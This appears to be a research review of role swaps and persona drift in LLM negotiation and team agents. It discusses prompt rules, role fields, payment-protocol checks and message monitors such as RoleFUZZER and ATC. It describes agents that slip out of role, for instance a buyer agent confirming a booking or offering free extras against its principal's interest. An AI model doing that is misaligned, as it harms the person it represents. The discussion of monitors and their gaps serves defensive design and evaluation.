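An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing when the deal closes. A scripted hotel could make its final offer at turn 3 in some conversations and at turn 10 in others, after a long discussion of breakfast and parking. If customer agents swapped roles equally often after both offers, the closing stage would be the cause. If they swapped more often after the late offer, their role would probably have weakened as the conversation went on.

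If the role weakens steadily during a conversation, a reminder every few turns makes sense. If the agent confuses its role when closing the deal, one reminder just before it accepts an offer might do more good than several earlier ones.

### A reminder that leaked into the conversation

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to prevent swaps by reminding agents of their role every few turns. Their program added the reminders to the agent's own past messages, and one customer agent copied the text into a reply to the hotel. The hotel agent was still in role, and reading "You are a customer agent" could have confused it. It presumably received the leaked text, but the researchers don't report whether it was confused.

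The researchers write that the reminders often increased role confusion, but they give only one example and no swap rates with and without reminders. In the example, the customer agent was already talking like a hotel before it reached the reminder. The reminder was also as ambiguous as the original instruction, because it didn't state that the agent was buying a room. The experiment is good evidence against adding reminders to an agent's own messages, but it shows little about reminders in general. The researchers had more success when they required agents to state their role in every message.

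### What to put in a reminder, and when

Leins and colleagues avoided the leak by putting each reminder in a separate message that only the agent could see. Each message had the user label and began with "System:", and the program deleted it after the agent's next reply.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day, in a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest part of the conversation on 18 ADHD symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model playing the student was losing its assigned character.

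The researchers compared two fixed reminders. One repeated the student's full description, and the other briefly told the agent to follow the persona in the system prompt. Some agents received a reminder after messages 8, 16 and 24, and others only when their score had moved more than about four points from its starting level. Another group received new instructions from a monitoring model, which compared the student's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour and described what to correct.

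| Reminder | Average score at first rating | Average score at last rating | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

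The percentages cover only the decline after message 8, when reminders could begin to work. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points, roughly 8 of them before that message. Even with specific corrections, the score fell by 7.7 points, almost 40% of the fall without reminders.

Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. Agents that received the fixed texts this way typically got four or five reminders instead of three. The full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed severe and moderate ADHD separately.

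The reminders also seemed to wear off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average in intervals with a full description and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline. Still, we would expect a short-lived effect, since the program deleted each reminder after one reply.

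The 87% result is harder to interpret. The monitoring model was given the student's scores on the same symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so it may have led the student to display those symptoms without making the portrayal more faithful. These agents also received more information than the others. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory and didn't measure whether the corrected conversations sounded natural or what the extra model calls cost.

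The judges saw only the latest four messages, which may explain some of the decline. A student who has already described forgetting homework and losing focus in class has less reason to mention these problems again, even while staying in character.

### One reminder in a coding session

Ding and colleagues tested a single reminder of about 78 tokens. They inserted two short exchanges between the coding session and the test question. In one, the user's message began "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences", and the assistant acknowledged it. In the other, the user asked for a command without any explanation, and the assistant gave one.

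They compared this reminder with three placebos that had the same structure but no reminder of identity, such as a request to convert kilometres to metres. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average scores out of 3 were as follows.

| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebos | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Single reminder | 2.91 |
| Instructions stated before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

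The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the reminder's improvement, so part of the reminder's effect came from interrupting the session with a short, orderly exchange. Repeating the instructions worked slightly better than the single reminder, but it used about twice as many tokens, and the repetition always came right before the question.

The effect of the single reminder lasted longer than that of the reminders in the ADHD study. Scores were still close to the maximum about 100 messages later, perhaps because the reminder stayed in the conversation history. Four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher when the same text appeared as a recent exchange than when it appeared in the system prompt, which fits the idea that recent text has more influence than instructions at the top.

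When the reminder contained only the identity text, the models returned to their usual manner but followed an instruction to output a bare command just 30% of the time or so. Their answers were more than 20 times as long as after filler text, apparently because the reminder prompted them to explain themselves. Adding the sample command largely fixed this. In other strict formats, such as tables and lists, the full reminder raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, but a placebo raised it to 89%.

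The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because some of the questions asked the model about its preferences after a reminder that it had no aesthetic preferences.

### Would reminders help a buyer?

Both studies measured persona drift, and neither counted role swaps. A simulated student can stop showing most of its ADHD symptoms without starting to act as the friend it is talking to, and a coding assistant can admit to liking Python without taking on the user's role.

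The coding result is especially hard to apply to a customer agent. The reminder told the model to be an AI assistant, which is what its developers had trained it to be. A customer agent needs a reminder to depart from the assistant's usual manner, which may be harder to follow. The ADHD study is closer because its agents also had to play a person with a problem, and its fixed texts slowed the drift by at most 38%.

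Together, the experiments suggest reminding the buyer of its role just before it makes a decision, in a separate message that the seller can't see. The reminder could read "You are buying this room for a traveller. The hotel wants $160. Accept, refuse or make a counteroffer." This is clearer than "You are a customer agent", and it tells the agent what a buyer should do next.

To test whether such a reminder works, researchers could pause many negotiations at the seller's final offer and continue each one in three ways, with the reminder, with a placebo message of the same length, and with no added message. They should count role swaps and also record prices, because an agent told to "accept, refuse or make a counteroffer" might stay in role but accept a bad offer sooner.

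## Assigning a fixed role in the prompt and in every message

A reminder is only as clear as the role description it repeats, and the description in the hotel trials was ambiguous. A clearer one might have prevented some swaps from the start. Researchers have been working on such descriptions since at least 2023, when Li and colleagues ran the CAMEL experiments.

Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. In one pair, a stock trader instructed a Python programmer who was building a trading bot. In some role flips, the agent that should have been in charge obeyed its assistant. Nobody intervened once a conversation had begun, so any safeguard against role flips had to be in the two system prompts.

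### The parts of the CAMEL prompt

With the roles from the trading-bot example filled in, the main parts are as follows.

| Wording | Agent that receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget you are a Python programmer and I am a stock trader" | Assistant (the user gets the reverse) | State the agent's own role and its partner's |
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Keep the assistant from taking control |
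| "You will always instruct me" | User | Keep the user in charge |
| "Solution:" at the start of every reply | Assistant | Keep the format constant and discourage empty promises such as "I will do something" |
| "Next request." at the end of every reply | Assistant | Hand the conversation back to the user |
| A code word once the task is complete | User | End the chat before the agents start thanking each other endlessly |

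Li and colleagues wrote each agent's prompt as if its partner were speaking. In the programmer's prompt, "I" and "me" refer to the trader, whose messages then arrive under the user label. Linking the partner's task role to that label might help a model keep track of the two sides, although the researchers don't mention this advantage.

They also thought that questions from the assistant could contribute to role flips, so in their prompt for programming tasks they told the assistant to answer questions and never ask any. An agent playing a hotel customer can't follow that rule because it has to ask what a room costs. CAMEL's roles are also easier to separate than those in a sale, because only one of its two agents may give instructions, while a buyer and a seller can both ask questions, make offers and refuse them. A rule for a buyer therefore has to name things that only the seller may do,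 such as confirming a booking or adding an extra for free.

### No test without the rule

Li and colleagues write that the prompt line "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" prevents role flips, but they don't report running the same conversations without it. Results in their appendix suggest that the line often failed. They generated 25,000 conversations, ten for each pairing of 50 assistant roles with 50 user roles, and stopped a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction. This was the most common reason for a conversation to end.

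Role flips were a less common ending in the programming conversations, most of which ended when they reached the model's length limit. The rule against asking questions may have helped, but the replies also contained long blocks of code, so these conversations probably reached the limit after fewer messages.

The researchers tested two other changes. In one version, they removed the fixed opening and ending, "Solution:" and "Next request." In another, they kept the original prompt and added a planner, which divided the task into smaller steps before the conversation started. With either change, more conversations ended with a completed task and fewer ended because the assistant gave an instruction, but the assistant also made more empty promises.

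The fixed format was meant to keep the conversation orderly, so it is surprising that role flips were more common with it. One possible reason is that "Next request." is a short command, so every reply added an order to the assistant's own history. Or the agents may have finished sooner without the format, which left less time for a flip.

The project's documentation still lists the same rules, including the fixed opening and ending. CAMEL-AI, which maintains the software, advertises "zero-role-flip agent collaboration" there without giving figures. The 2023 results don't support that claim, at least for gpt-3.5-turbo.

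Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without extra guidance in the prompt in *Mind Your Own Role*. Their agents worked in software teams, where the usual problem is an agent that does a colleague's job, such as a reviewer who rewrites the code. Adding examples of good and bad behaviour to the role description lowered the share of tasks with such a lapse from 43% to 26% in one system and from 25% to 19% in another. The better prompt helped a good deal but still left many lapses. These were small open models with a shared goal, so the effect on a buyer could be quite different.

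### Three descriptions of a hotel customer

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested three descriptions of each agent's identity. The paper's full prompts for the hotel customer contain the following descriptions.

| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a customer agent." |
| Behavioral | A customer agent booking a hotel room, with the instruction "Act as someone who needs accommodation" and a goal of finding the best value |
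| Identity boundary | A customer agent booking a room "for yourself", which represents only the customer's interests and is "not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals" |

The instructions below the description, including the budget and the scoring rule, stayed the same. The hotel agent also had three versions, and in the strongest one it was responsible for the hotel's success but not for the customer's budget.

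Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped roles in 64 to 73% of conversations whichever description it received. The paper gives the same range for this model's rates in the three sales domains, which may be a coincidence. The text gives no figures by prompt for the other models, but it describes the response of OpenAI's models as mixed and the overall improvements as modest.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a useful improvement in a single model. If the researchers divided GPT-4o's roughly 90 sales conversations evenly among the three descriptions, each description had about 30. GPT-4o swapped roles in about a third of its sales conversations, so the swap rates for two descriptions would have had to differ by about 24 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. A description that reduced the swap rate from 33% to 15% could have been mistaken for chance variation.

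### What the customer's instructions left unclear

All three descriptions keep the ambiguous term "customer agent". The term is clearer next to "hotel agent", because the pair shows that each agent belongs to the party in its name, but the customer's model never receives the hotel's prompt.

The instructions that follow also seem to describe a seller in places. One line reads "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", although a guest doesn't set prices or assign rooms. The hotel's prompt has a very similar line about "flexibility in pricing and upselling rooms". Both prompts offer a commission, and the customer's scoring rule lists money saved under the heading "Profit".

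These instructions would make sense for a travel agent, who can earn a commission by booking rooms for other people. But a travel agent also writes to clients, and in these trials only the hotel read the messages.

The customer's printed instructions explain that the agent is booking a room for a human, but not that the messages it receives will come from the hotel. The hotel's instructions are clearer, since they cover what to do when "the customer" needs information that the hotel agent doesn't have. This difference may partly explain why customers swapped roles more often than sellers did. The CAMEL prompt avoids the problem by naming both roles in its opening sentence.

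The identity boundary version introduces a contradiction. The agent is booking the room "for yourself", but a few lines later it is booking "on behalf of a human". It must also represent "the customer's interests", as if the customer were someone else, and then look for the best booking for "your needs". The researchers leave out "for yourself" when they describe the three versions in the main text, so it isn't certain which wording the agents received.

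The boundary is also weaker than its name suggests. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe this version as directly instructing agents not to adopt their partner's role or language, but the printed wording covers only whose interests the agent represents and what it is responsible for. It doesn't forbid confirming a booking, offering extras or welcoming a guest. The agent that booked John Smith's room had already secured a good price when it welcomed him to the hotel, so it could have complied fully with the printed wording.

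### Can a better prompt solve the problem?

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't eliminate role swaps, but their evidence is weaker than that. They showed that three unclear role descriptions all failed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they didn't test one that clearly named the buyer, the seller and the acts reserved for the seller.

They may still be right. GPT-5 seldom swapped roles with the same prompts, so the unclear wording didn't mislead every model, and a model it did mislead might also misread clearer wording. The software teams kept overstepping their roles even when the prompt included examples. People who set up shopping agents will also write unclear instructions, so a model that keeps its role only when the prompt is perfect would be of limited use.

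Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, described the role more clearly. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, buy headphones for a consumer. To stop it from slipping into the role of a shop assistant, they included "You are NOT the seller or a sales assistant. You are the customer." in the prompt. They don't report how often it slipped with or without these lines. Their conversations also ended after at most four exchanges, and most swaps in the sales study came later than that.

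Researchers could test how much the wording matters by correcting one flaw at a time. They could replace "customer agent" with "buyer", then tell the agent that it is writing to the hotel, then list what only the hotel may do. If Gemini 2.5 Flash still swapped roles in two thirds of its conversations after all three changes, the case against relying on prompts would be much stronger.

### A role field before every message

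The most successful remedy that Shekkizhar and colleagues tried was to have each agent state its role every time it wrote. They called this a structured response. Instead of plain text, the agent had to fill in a form with two fields:

1. `role`, a short description of the agent's identity or role.
2. `message`, the complete reply to its partner.

For the hotel customer, the first field might contain "customer agent booking a hotel room" and the second "Could you do $135?" The program passed only the message to the hotel, so the role text couldn't leak the way the failed reminders had.

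The role field can influence the message only if it comes first, because each word a model writes depends on the text before it. The system prompt may be thousands of tokens back by the time the hotel makes its final offer, but the role field comes immediately before the message.

The role field might also weaken the feedback Luo and Laban describe, in which one slip makes the next more likely. If the program keeps the role fields in an agent's history, the history repeats statements such as "I am the buyer", which should make the agent less likely to treat a single slip as a pattern to continue. The sales study doesn't specify whether its program kept the fields.

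With a role field, an agent can still swap roles in two ways. It can enter the wrong role, or it can enter the right one and then write a message that doesn't fit. If $q$ is the share of messages with the right role in the field, the chance that a message is out of role is

$$q \cdot s_{\text{right}} + (1 - q) \cdot s_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the chances of an out-of-role message after a right or wrong entry. Suppose an agent entered the wrong role in 1% of its messages, always acted on it, and otherwise never slipped. Over nine messages, that would produce a swap in about 9% of conversations. A simple program could catch all of these by reading the field. It would catch none of the swaps that follow a correct entry, so it would be useful to know how common each kind is, but the researchers don't report this.

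A developer could also have the program fill in the field with a fixed entry such as "buyer". This would prevent wrong entries, but the field would no longer show when the agent had lost track of its role.

### What to compare the 9% with

With the role field, agents swapped roles in about 9% of conversations across the three sales domains. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested the field only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They left out the Gemini 2.5 models because these failed when they had to use tools and produce structured output together. The 9% is therefore not directly comparable with the overall averages of 33 to 38% without the field, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest swap rate in the study.

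The paper's text doesn't give an average for the tested models without the field, but we can estimate one. The reasoning models averaged 32.8%. If there were five and each counted equally, their rates add up to 164 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for about 68 of these and GPT-5 for about 6. That leaves about 90 for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average of about 30%.

The test covered 24 configurations, which would fit 12 customer settings (each a model at one level of reasoning effort) paired with each of the two OpenAI sellers. The estimate below assumes this pairing.

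| Customer model | Settings | Estimated swap rate without the field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 6% |
| o3 | 3 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 30% |
| Weighted average | 12 | 22% |

A drop from 22% to 9% means the role field removed about 60% of the swaps. This estimate depends heavily on the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which determines how much of the 90 points is left for o3 and Sonnet. If that rate was 14%, the baseline would be 27% rather than 22%, and the role field would have removed about two thirds of the swaps. If it was 60%, the baseline would be 14%, and the role field would have removed about a third.

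The judge's mistakes add to the uncertainty. For a reported rate of 9%, the two corrections based on the human review give a true rate of about 12% or about 3%. Even so, the role field is better supported by evidence than any of the three descriptions.

It is less clear whether stating the role caused the improvement. Filling in a form may make a model write less like a chat assistant, and even the placebo messages had some effect in the coding sessions. A fair test would include a form with an irrelevant first field, such as the day of the week. The researchers also don't report whether the role field changed the prices agents agreed on.

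### When a detailed role gives away the budget

A developer might try to strengthen the buyer's role by describing the customer's occupation, habits and tastes. Alavi and Nozari found that such a description can reveal how much the customer is willing to pay, even if it doesn't mention a budget.

They ran 720 conversations in which a buyer agent shopped for headphones. In half of them, the agent received a description of one of six consumers, such as a graduate student who needed headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers had assigned each consumer a maximum price between $50 and $500, which the agent never saw. In the other half, the agent received one of the same six amounts as a budget, with strict instructions to keep it confidential.

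Afterwards, a separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 read each transcript and estimated the most that the buyer would pay. This copy was not the seller, and it had no access to the price list. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the estimates,

$$\hat{w} = a + b\,w$$

where $w$ is the assigned maximum and $\hat{w}$ the estimate. A slope $b$ of 1 means that the estimate rises by a dollar for every dollar in the customer's maximum. If $b$ is 0, the estimates don't follow the maximum at all.

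| What the buyer or the reader received | Slope |
|---|---|
| Buyer had a description of the consumer | 1.00 |
| Buyer had a description without any financial words | 0.85 |
| Reader had transcripts with the consumer's personal details removed | 0.93 |
| Buyer had a confidential budget | 0.21 |

Alavi and Nozari call the cause role coherence, meaning that an agent shops the way the person in its description would. The student's agent questioned whether a $90 pair was worth $40 more than a $50 pair. The audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $399.99. The agents didn't disobey any instruction, so the researchers argue that a better prompt can't stop the leak. They suggest changing the system instead, such as by adding an intermediary that hides who the agent is shopping for, though this would also make the shopping less personal.

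The estimates were inexact despite the slope of 1.00. The average estimate for the student was $88 instead of $50, and only 58% of all estimates for described consumers were within 25% of the assigned maximum. The reader also relied on the prices the seller had quoted. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts, it still ranked the six consumers correctly, but its average estimate for the audiophile rose to $1,390.

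Removing personal details from the transcripts is a weaker test than it seems, because the seller had already responded to those details. In one conversation, the student's agent opened by mentioning its studies and asking for something inexpensive, and the seller recommended a $50 pair. The researchers later removed the personal details but kept the products and prices, so the reader could learn something about the consumer from the seller's recommendations as well as from how the buyer shopped.

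The experiment also doesn't show that a seller would charge more. The seller had a fixed price list, could offer a discount of up to 10%, and never received the estimates. Every agent ran on the same model, which might be unusually good at reading its own behaviour. Still, a hotel that correctly guesses a guest would pay $150 has little reason to lower its price to $140.

The safest prompt for a buyer agent probably describes the agent's side of the transaction precisely and its customer only as far as the purchase requires. This may involve a trade-off, because fuller reminders in the ADHD study slowed persona drift somewhat more than short ones. But a buyer agent doesn't need details such as its customer's occupation to avoid confusing its role with the hotel's.

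### A sample specification for a buyer

The specification below is for an agent booking a hotel room. Only the role field has a measured effect on role swaps between buyers and sellers. The other lines correct flaws in earlier prompts or address mistakes in individual transcripts, and nobody has tested the whole set.

| Line in the specification | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| "You are the buyer. You are booking a room for a traveller, who is not in this conversation." | "Customer agent" can also mean someone who serves customers, and the strongest description that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested was inconsistent about who needed the room. |
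| "Every message you receive comes from the hotel's sales agent." | Li and colleagues named the partner's role in the opening sentence. The hotel customer's printed instructions didn't, and some customer agents confused the hotel with the traveller. |
| "You may ask questions, make offers, accept an offer or leave without booking." | The original instructions gave the customer flexibility in "room assignments", which is the hotel's job. |
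| "Only the hotel can set prices, add extras, confirm a booking or welcome a guest. Never do these things yourself." | The tested boundary covered interests and responsibilities but no specific acts. Customer agents added a free camera in a car sale and welcomed a guest to a hotel. |
| "Write 'Could you include late checkout?', not 'I can include late checkout for you.'" | Yang and colleagues reduced role lapses in software teams by adding good and bad examples. |
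| "The room needs a king bed and Wi-Fi. Pay at most $150 a night, including extras. Keep this limit private." | Alavi and Nozari found that a confidential budget revealed much less than a description of the customer. |
| "Before each message, write 'buyer for the traveller' in the role field." | With a role field, GPT and Sonnet agents swapped roles in about 9% of conversations, compared with an estimated 14 to 27% without one. |
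| "Once the hotel confirms the booking, end the conversation." | John Smith's agent swapped roles in a message that it had no need to send. |

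## Checking messages and limiting powers by role

Clear instructions and a role field both rely on the model to stay in its role. A program outside the model can limit what each agent can do and check each message before the other side receives it.

### Announcing a booking and making one

In the hotel trials, only the hotel agent had the booking tool, so a customer agent could announce a booking but couldn't make one. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that such tools also reinforce an agent's role, yet customer agents still spoke as if they were the hotel.

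The tool limit didn't protect the buyer from a bad price either. The booking tool accepted any price from $0 to $10,000 a night and had no field to show that the customer had agreed. When the hotel agent took an ambiguous message about Room 103 as a yes, the tool couldn't check whether the customer had accepted.

In a safer design, the customer agent would accept a particular offer at a particular price by calling a tool, and the booking tool would work only after a matching acceptance. A message that ended "would you like to finalize this booking?" would then not commit anyone. The program could also refuse any acceptance above the traveller's limit. A confused agent might still accept a poor offer below that limit, but it would have to do so explicitly.

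### Buyers and sellers in current protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, works along these lines. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the shopping agent from the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the provider of the payment credential, and the trusted screen on which the user gives consent. Buying and selling depend on digital signatures, which a model can't produce just by writing a sentence. If a traveller lets an agent book a room alone, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

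1. The traveller approves a set of limits on the trusted screen. These signed limits, called open mandates, include the agent's public key.
2. The hotel signs a checkout that lists the room and the price.
3. The agent signs two further mandates, one for this exact checkout and one for its payment.
4. The hotel's program checks that the checkout is the one it issued and that it meets the traveller's limits. The credential provider checks the payment in the same way.
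5. The hotel and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 requires deterministic code to make these checks, even when a language model handles the conversation. According to a guide by the company Eco, the limits on a payment can include a budget, a price range and a list of sellers the agent may pay.

Applied to the four swaps from the sales study, the checks would probably have these effects.

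| Swap by the customer agent | Likely effect of AP2's checks |
|---|---|
| Welcomes John Smith to the hotel | None, because the message moves no money |
| Answers the $160 offer for Room 103 as if it were the hotel | The payment fails if the traveller has set a firm limit of $150 |
| Adds a backup camera to the car for free | None, if the dealer signs a checkout for $35,000 |
| Offers to supply 100,000 battery cells | The offer has no effect unless a merchant signs a checkout |

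The spending limit protects the traveller from a high price, whatever caused it. It would also have stopped the customer agent that accepted $175 without leaving its role. But it would not stop a confused agent from paying $149 for a room it could have got for $130. In the car sale, the dealer would need its own program to refuse unauthorised discounts, since AP2 makes the merchant responsible for prices.

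The AP2 specification allows one entity to play several roles, or even all five, if it takes on the duties of each, so it doesn't permanently make one agent a buyer and another a seller. It also leaves the design of communication between the roles to other protocols.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that Google published for messages between agents. An early extension to it, for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), requires each agent to publish a card that lists at least one role, such as "shopper" or "merchant". The sample card belongs to a "Travel Agent" whose role is "shopper". A program can read that entry without guessing what a travel agent does, so it is clearer than a label such as "customer agent". But a sample purchase request in the same document has "user" in its role field, where "role" identifies the speaker rather than the agent's task.

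The A2A specification defines a client, which starts a request, and a server, which processes it, but no buyer or seller. Tyk's *A2A protocol* calls client and server "fluid roles" because any agent can be either. A hotel that contacted a traveller's agent about a changed booking would be the client, though it would still be the seller.

A2A helps establish who is talking. The 2025 version of the A2A specification requires servers to authenticate every request, and version 1.0 lets an agent's owner sign its card, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the agent's next message may still not fit the role on it. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* points out that companies that deploy the agents still have to decide what each one may do.

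According to Eco, the Agentic Commerce Protocol handles checkout and AP2 handles authorisation. This division doesn't show whether the Agentic Commerce Protocol ties buying and selling powers to separate identities.

### Ending the conversation

To catch an agent that speaks out of role, a program has to check the wording of its messages. In the CAMEL project, Li and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the assistant agent gave an instruction, but they let the user agent go three rounds without giving one. The stricter rule for the assistant makes sense because an instruction from it reverses the roles, while a user agent that doesn't give one may only be saying thank you.

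A sale has no equally simple test. A program could look for phrases such as "We look forward to welcoming you", but it would miss "I can include the backup camera for you" unless someone had listed that too.

Stopping a conversation whenever a message is flagged also means that false alarms end good conversations. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of good messages, independently of each other. If an agent sends nine messages per conversation and never leaves its role, the program would still end 37% of its conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would end about 9%.

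### A model that reads each message

A language model can recognise role swaps whose wording is not on any list of phrases. A judge like the one in the sales study could read each message before the program delivers it, but it would have less evidence because it couldn't see how the conversation continued.

Most of the judge's alarms could be false even if it were fairly accurate. Suppose that 2% of messages are out of role, and that the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 messages, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Asking the agent to rewrite a flagged message therefore makes more sense than ending the conversation.

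In *RoleFUZZER*, which tests chatbots with simulated users, a monitoring model checks each message from the simulated user before the chatbot receives it. If the message doesn't fit the user's role or goal, the monitor sends it back to be rewritten, and after three failed attempts the program ends the conversation. The monitor revised 16% of the messages. In a sample of 80 conversations, human raters found that about 95% of the simulated user's messages kept acceptably to its role.

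This is encouraging for buyers, whose role resembles a simulated user's. But the researchers don't report how many messages would have been acceptable without the monitor. The system also ran on a single model, GPT-5-mini, which may overlook its own habits when checking what it wrote.

The receiving side can also use such a check. When a customer wrote that it could include a camera, the dealer's program could have held back the sales agent's "Perfect!" and had the agent ask, "Do you want us to include the camera at $35,000?" The question would have made clear that the customer was requesting the camera and that the dealer could refuse.

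### How ATC scores a message

*ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) describes a more elaborate check called Agent Trajectory Control, designed for teams whose agents have different jobs, such as planning, looking things up and verifying results. Each agent has a role contract that sets out the kinds of statement it may make, what it must do and what it must not do. The contract for an agent playing a hotel customer might allow questions and offers but prohibit confirming a booking.

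ATC turns each proposed message into a vector that represents what the message does. The researchers use role descriptions and sample messages to find a set of directions in the same space for each role. ATC then calculates four scores:

1. Deviation is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside the agent's own role.
2. Leakage is the squared length of the part that lies within the other agents' roles.
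3. The speech-act score adds up a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, in each kind of act that the role doesn't allow.
4. The rule score counts the prohibited things the agent did and the required things it failed to do.

The weighted sum, which the researchers call role-drift energy, is

$$E = D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{leak}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{speech}} + 0.75\,D_{\text{rules}}$$

In a pilot study, messages had an average energy of 0.36 when they fitted their author's role and 1.47 when they didn't.

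In an invented two-dimensional example, the buyer's direction is (1, 0) and the seller's is (0.6, 0.8). A customer agent proposes the message "Your booking is confirmed", whose vector is (0.5, 0.8). The classifier labels the message as confirming a transaction, which a buyer may not do, with 80% confidence, and the message breaks one rule.

| Score | Calculation | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
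| Deviation | 0.8² | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Leakage | (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8)² | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Speech acts | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Rules | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | | 2.67 |

The total is well above the pilot's average for messages that were out of role. In this example, though, even a message that pointed exactly in the buyer's direction would have a leakage score of 0.36, because the buyer's and seller's directions overlap. This overlap could be large in a real sale. The vectors come from a general text-embedding model, which may place "Could you include breakfast?" and "I can include breakfast" close together because they share most of their words and their topic.

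### Rewriting the message

ATC next calculates a target for a better version. The target has to lie within the agent's own role, close to the original message and away from other roles:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z' \in S}\left(\lVert z' - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Q z' \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $z$ is the original vector, $S$ is the space of the agent's role, $Qz'$ is the part of the new vector that lies within other roles, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that part counts. In the example, the target must have the form $(c, 0)$, so ATC would minimise

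$$(c - 0.5)^2 + 0.64 + \lambda (0.6c)^2$$

The solution is

$$c = \frac{0.5}{1 + 0.36\lambda}$$

The buyer coefficient $c$ is about 0.37 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.42 when $\lambda = 0.5$, the researchers' preferred value. When a role has only one direction, the formula can only shorten the vector. ATC uses 16 directions per role, so the target can also weight some parts of the role more heavily than others.

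A language model then rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that should only store information wrote that the user should choose option B because it was cheaper. The model replaced this recommendation with a statement that the agent would store the fact that option B had the lowest cost.

Maliha and colleagues don't explain how a model that accepts only text uses a target vector. They prove that the target is at least as good as a simple projection onto the role, but the proof covers only the vector, not the words the model then writes. They also say that the new version is checked before it enters the conversation, but in the printed procedure ATC calculates the new score and releases the message whatever the score is. Anyone who uses the method for purchases should add a step that blocks a message after repeated failures, as *RoleFUZZER*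 does.

### Results in a team of twelve

The researchers' hardest test used twelve agents running on at least five families of models. The tasks came from EntCollabBench, a collection of office workflows with permissions and approvals. An automated judge checked whether each message fit its author's role. In a separate stress test, the researchers asked an agent to do another agent's job.

| Method | Messages in role | Tasks completed | Tasks completed in the stress test |
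|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% | 42.5% |
| Role field in every message | 72.6% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| Fixed workflow | 78.2% | 66.8% | 57.9% |
| ATC | 93.5% | 76.4% | 70.8% |

The fixed workflow set the order in which agents communicated. Two methods that edit a model's internal numbers kept 74.8% and 76.6% of messages in role, slightly worse than the workflow. ATC also came first in two other stress tests. In one, a correct result reached an agent that had no authority to act on it. In the other, the researchers revised an earlier decision partway through.

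ATC removed 80% of the role lapses that occurred with prompts alone, while the role field removed 16%. In the sales study, a role field removed about 60% of swaps, although that estimate is very uncertain. The two studies also count differently, so ATC's 93.5% doesn't mean that it would keep more sales free of swaps than the role field did. If 6.5% of a buyer's messages were out of role, independently of each other, 45% of nine-message conversations would contain at least one lapse.

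The agents in these teams shared a goal, and one operator could check all of them. A traveller's program can rewrite its own agent's messages but not the hotel's. The smallest team in the study had five agents, and the paper gives no results for that size without ATC, so the benefit for a pair is unknown.

### Which parts of ATC matter

Maliha and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the twelve-agent test.

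| Part removed | Messages in role | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 76.4% |
| Deviation score | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Leakage score | 84.3% | 70.4% |
| Speech-act score | 87.5% | 72.1% |
| Rule score | 86.8% | 71.6% |
| Rewriting | 82.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers conclude that the geometric representation of roles is the main mechanism, but the result without rewriting makes this hard to accept. If ATC only scores messages and releases them unchanged, 67.4% of them should be in role, the same as with prompts alone. The reported figure is 82.9%. Something else in the system must have changed the messages, but the paper doesn't explain what.

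The researchers also left out a simpler comparison, in which a model revises every message using only the role description and the rules, without any vectors. Any second attempt might improve a message, so this test would show how much the geometry adds. Their "hard role reminder" comparison has the same results as the role field, so it is probably the same run under another name.

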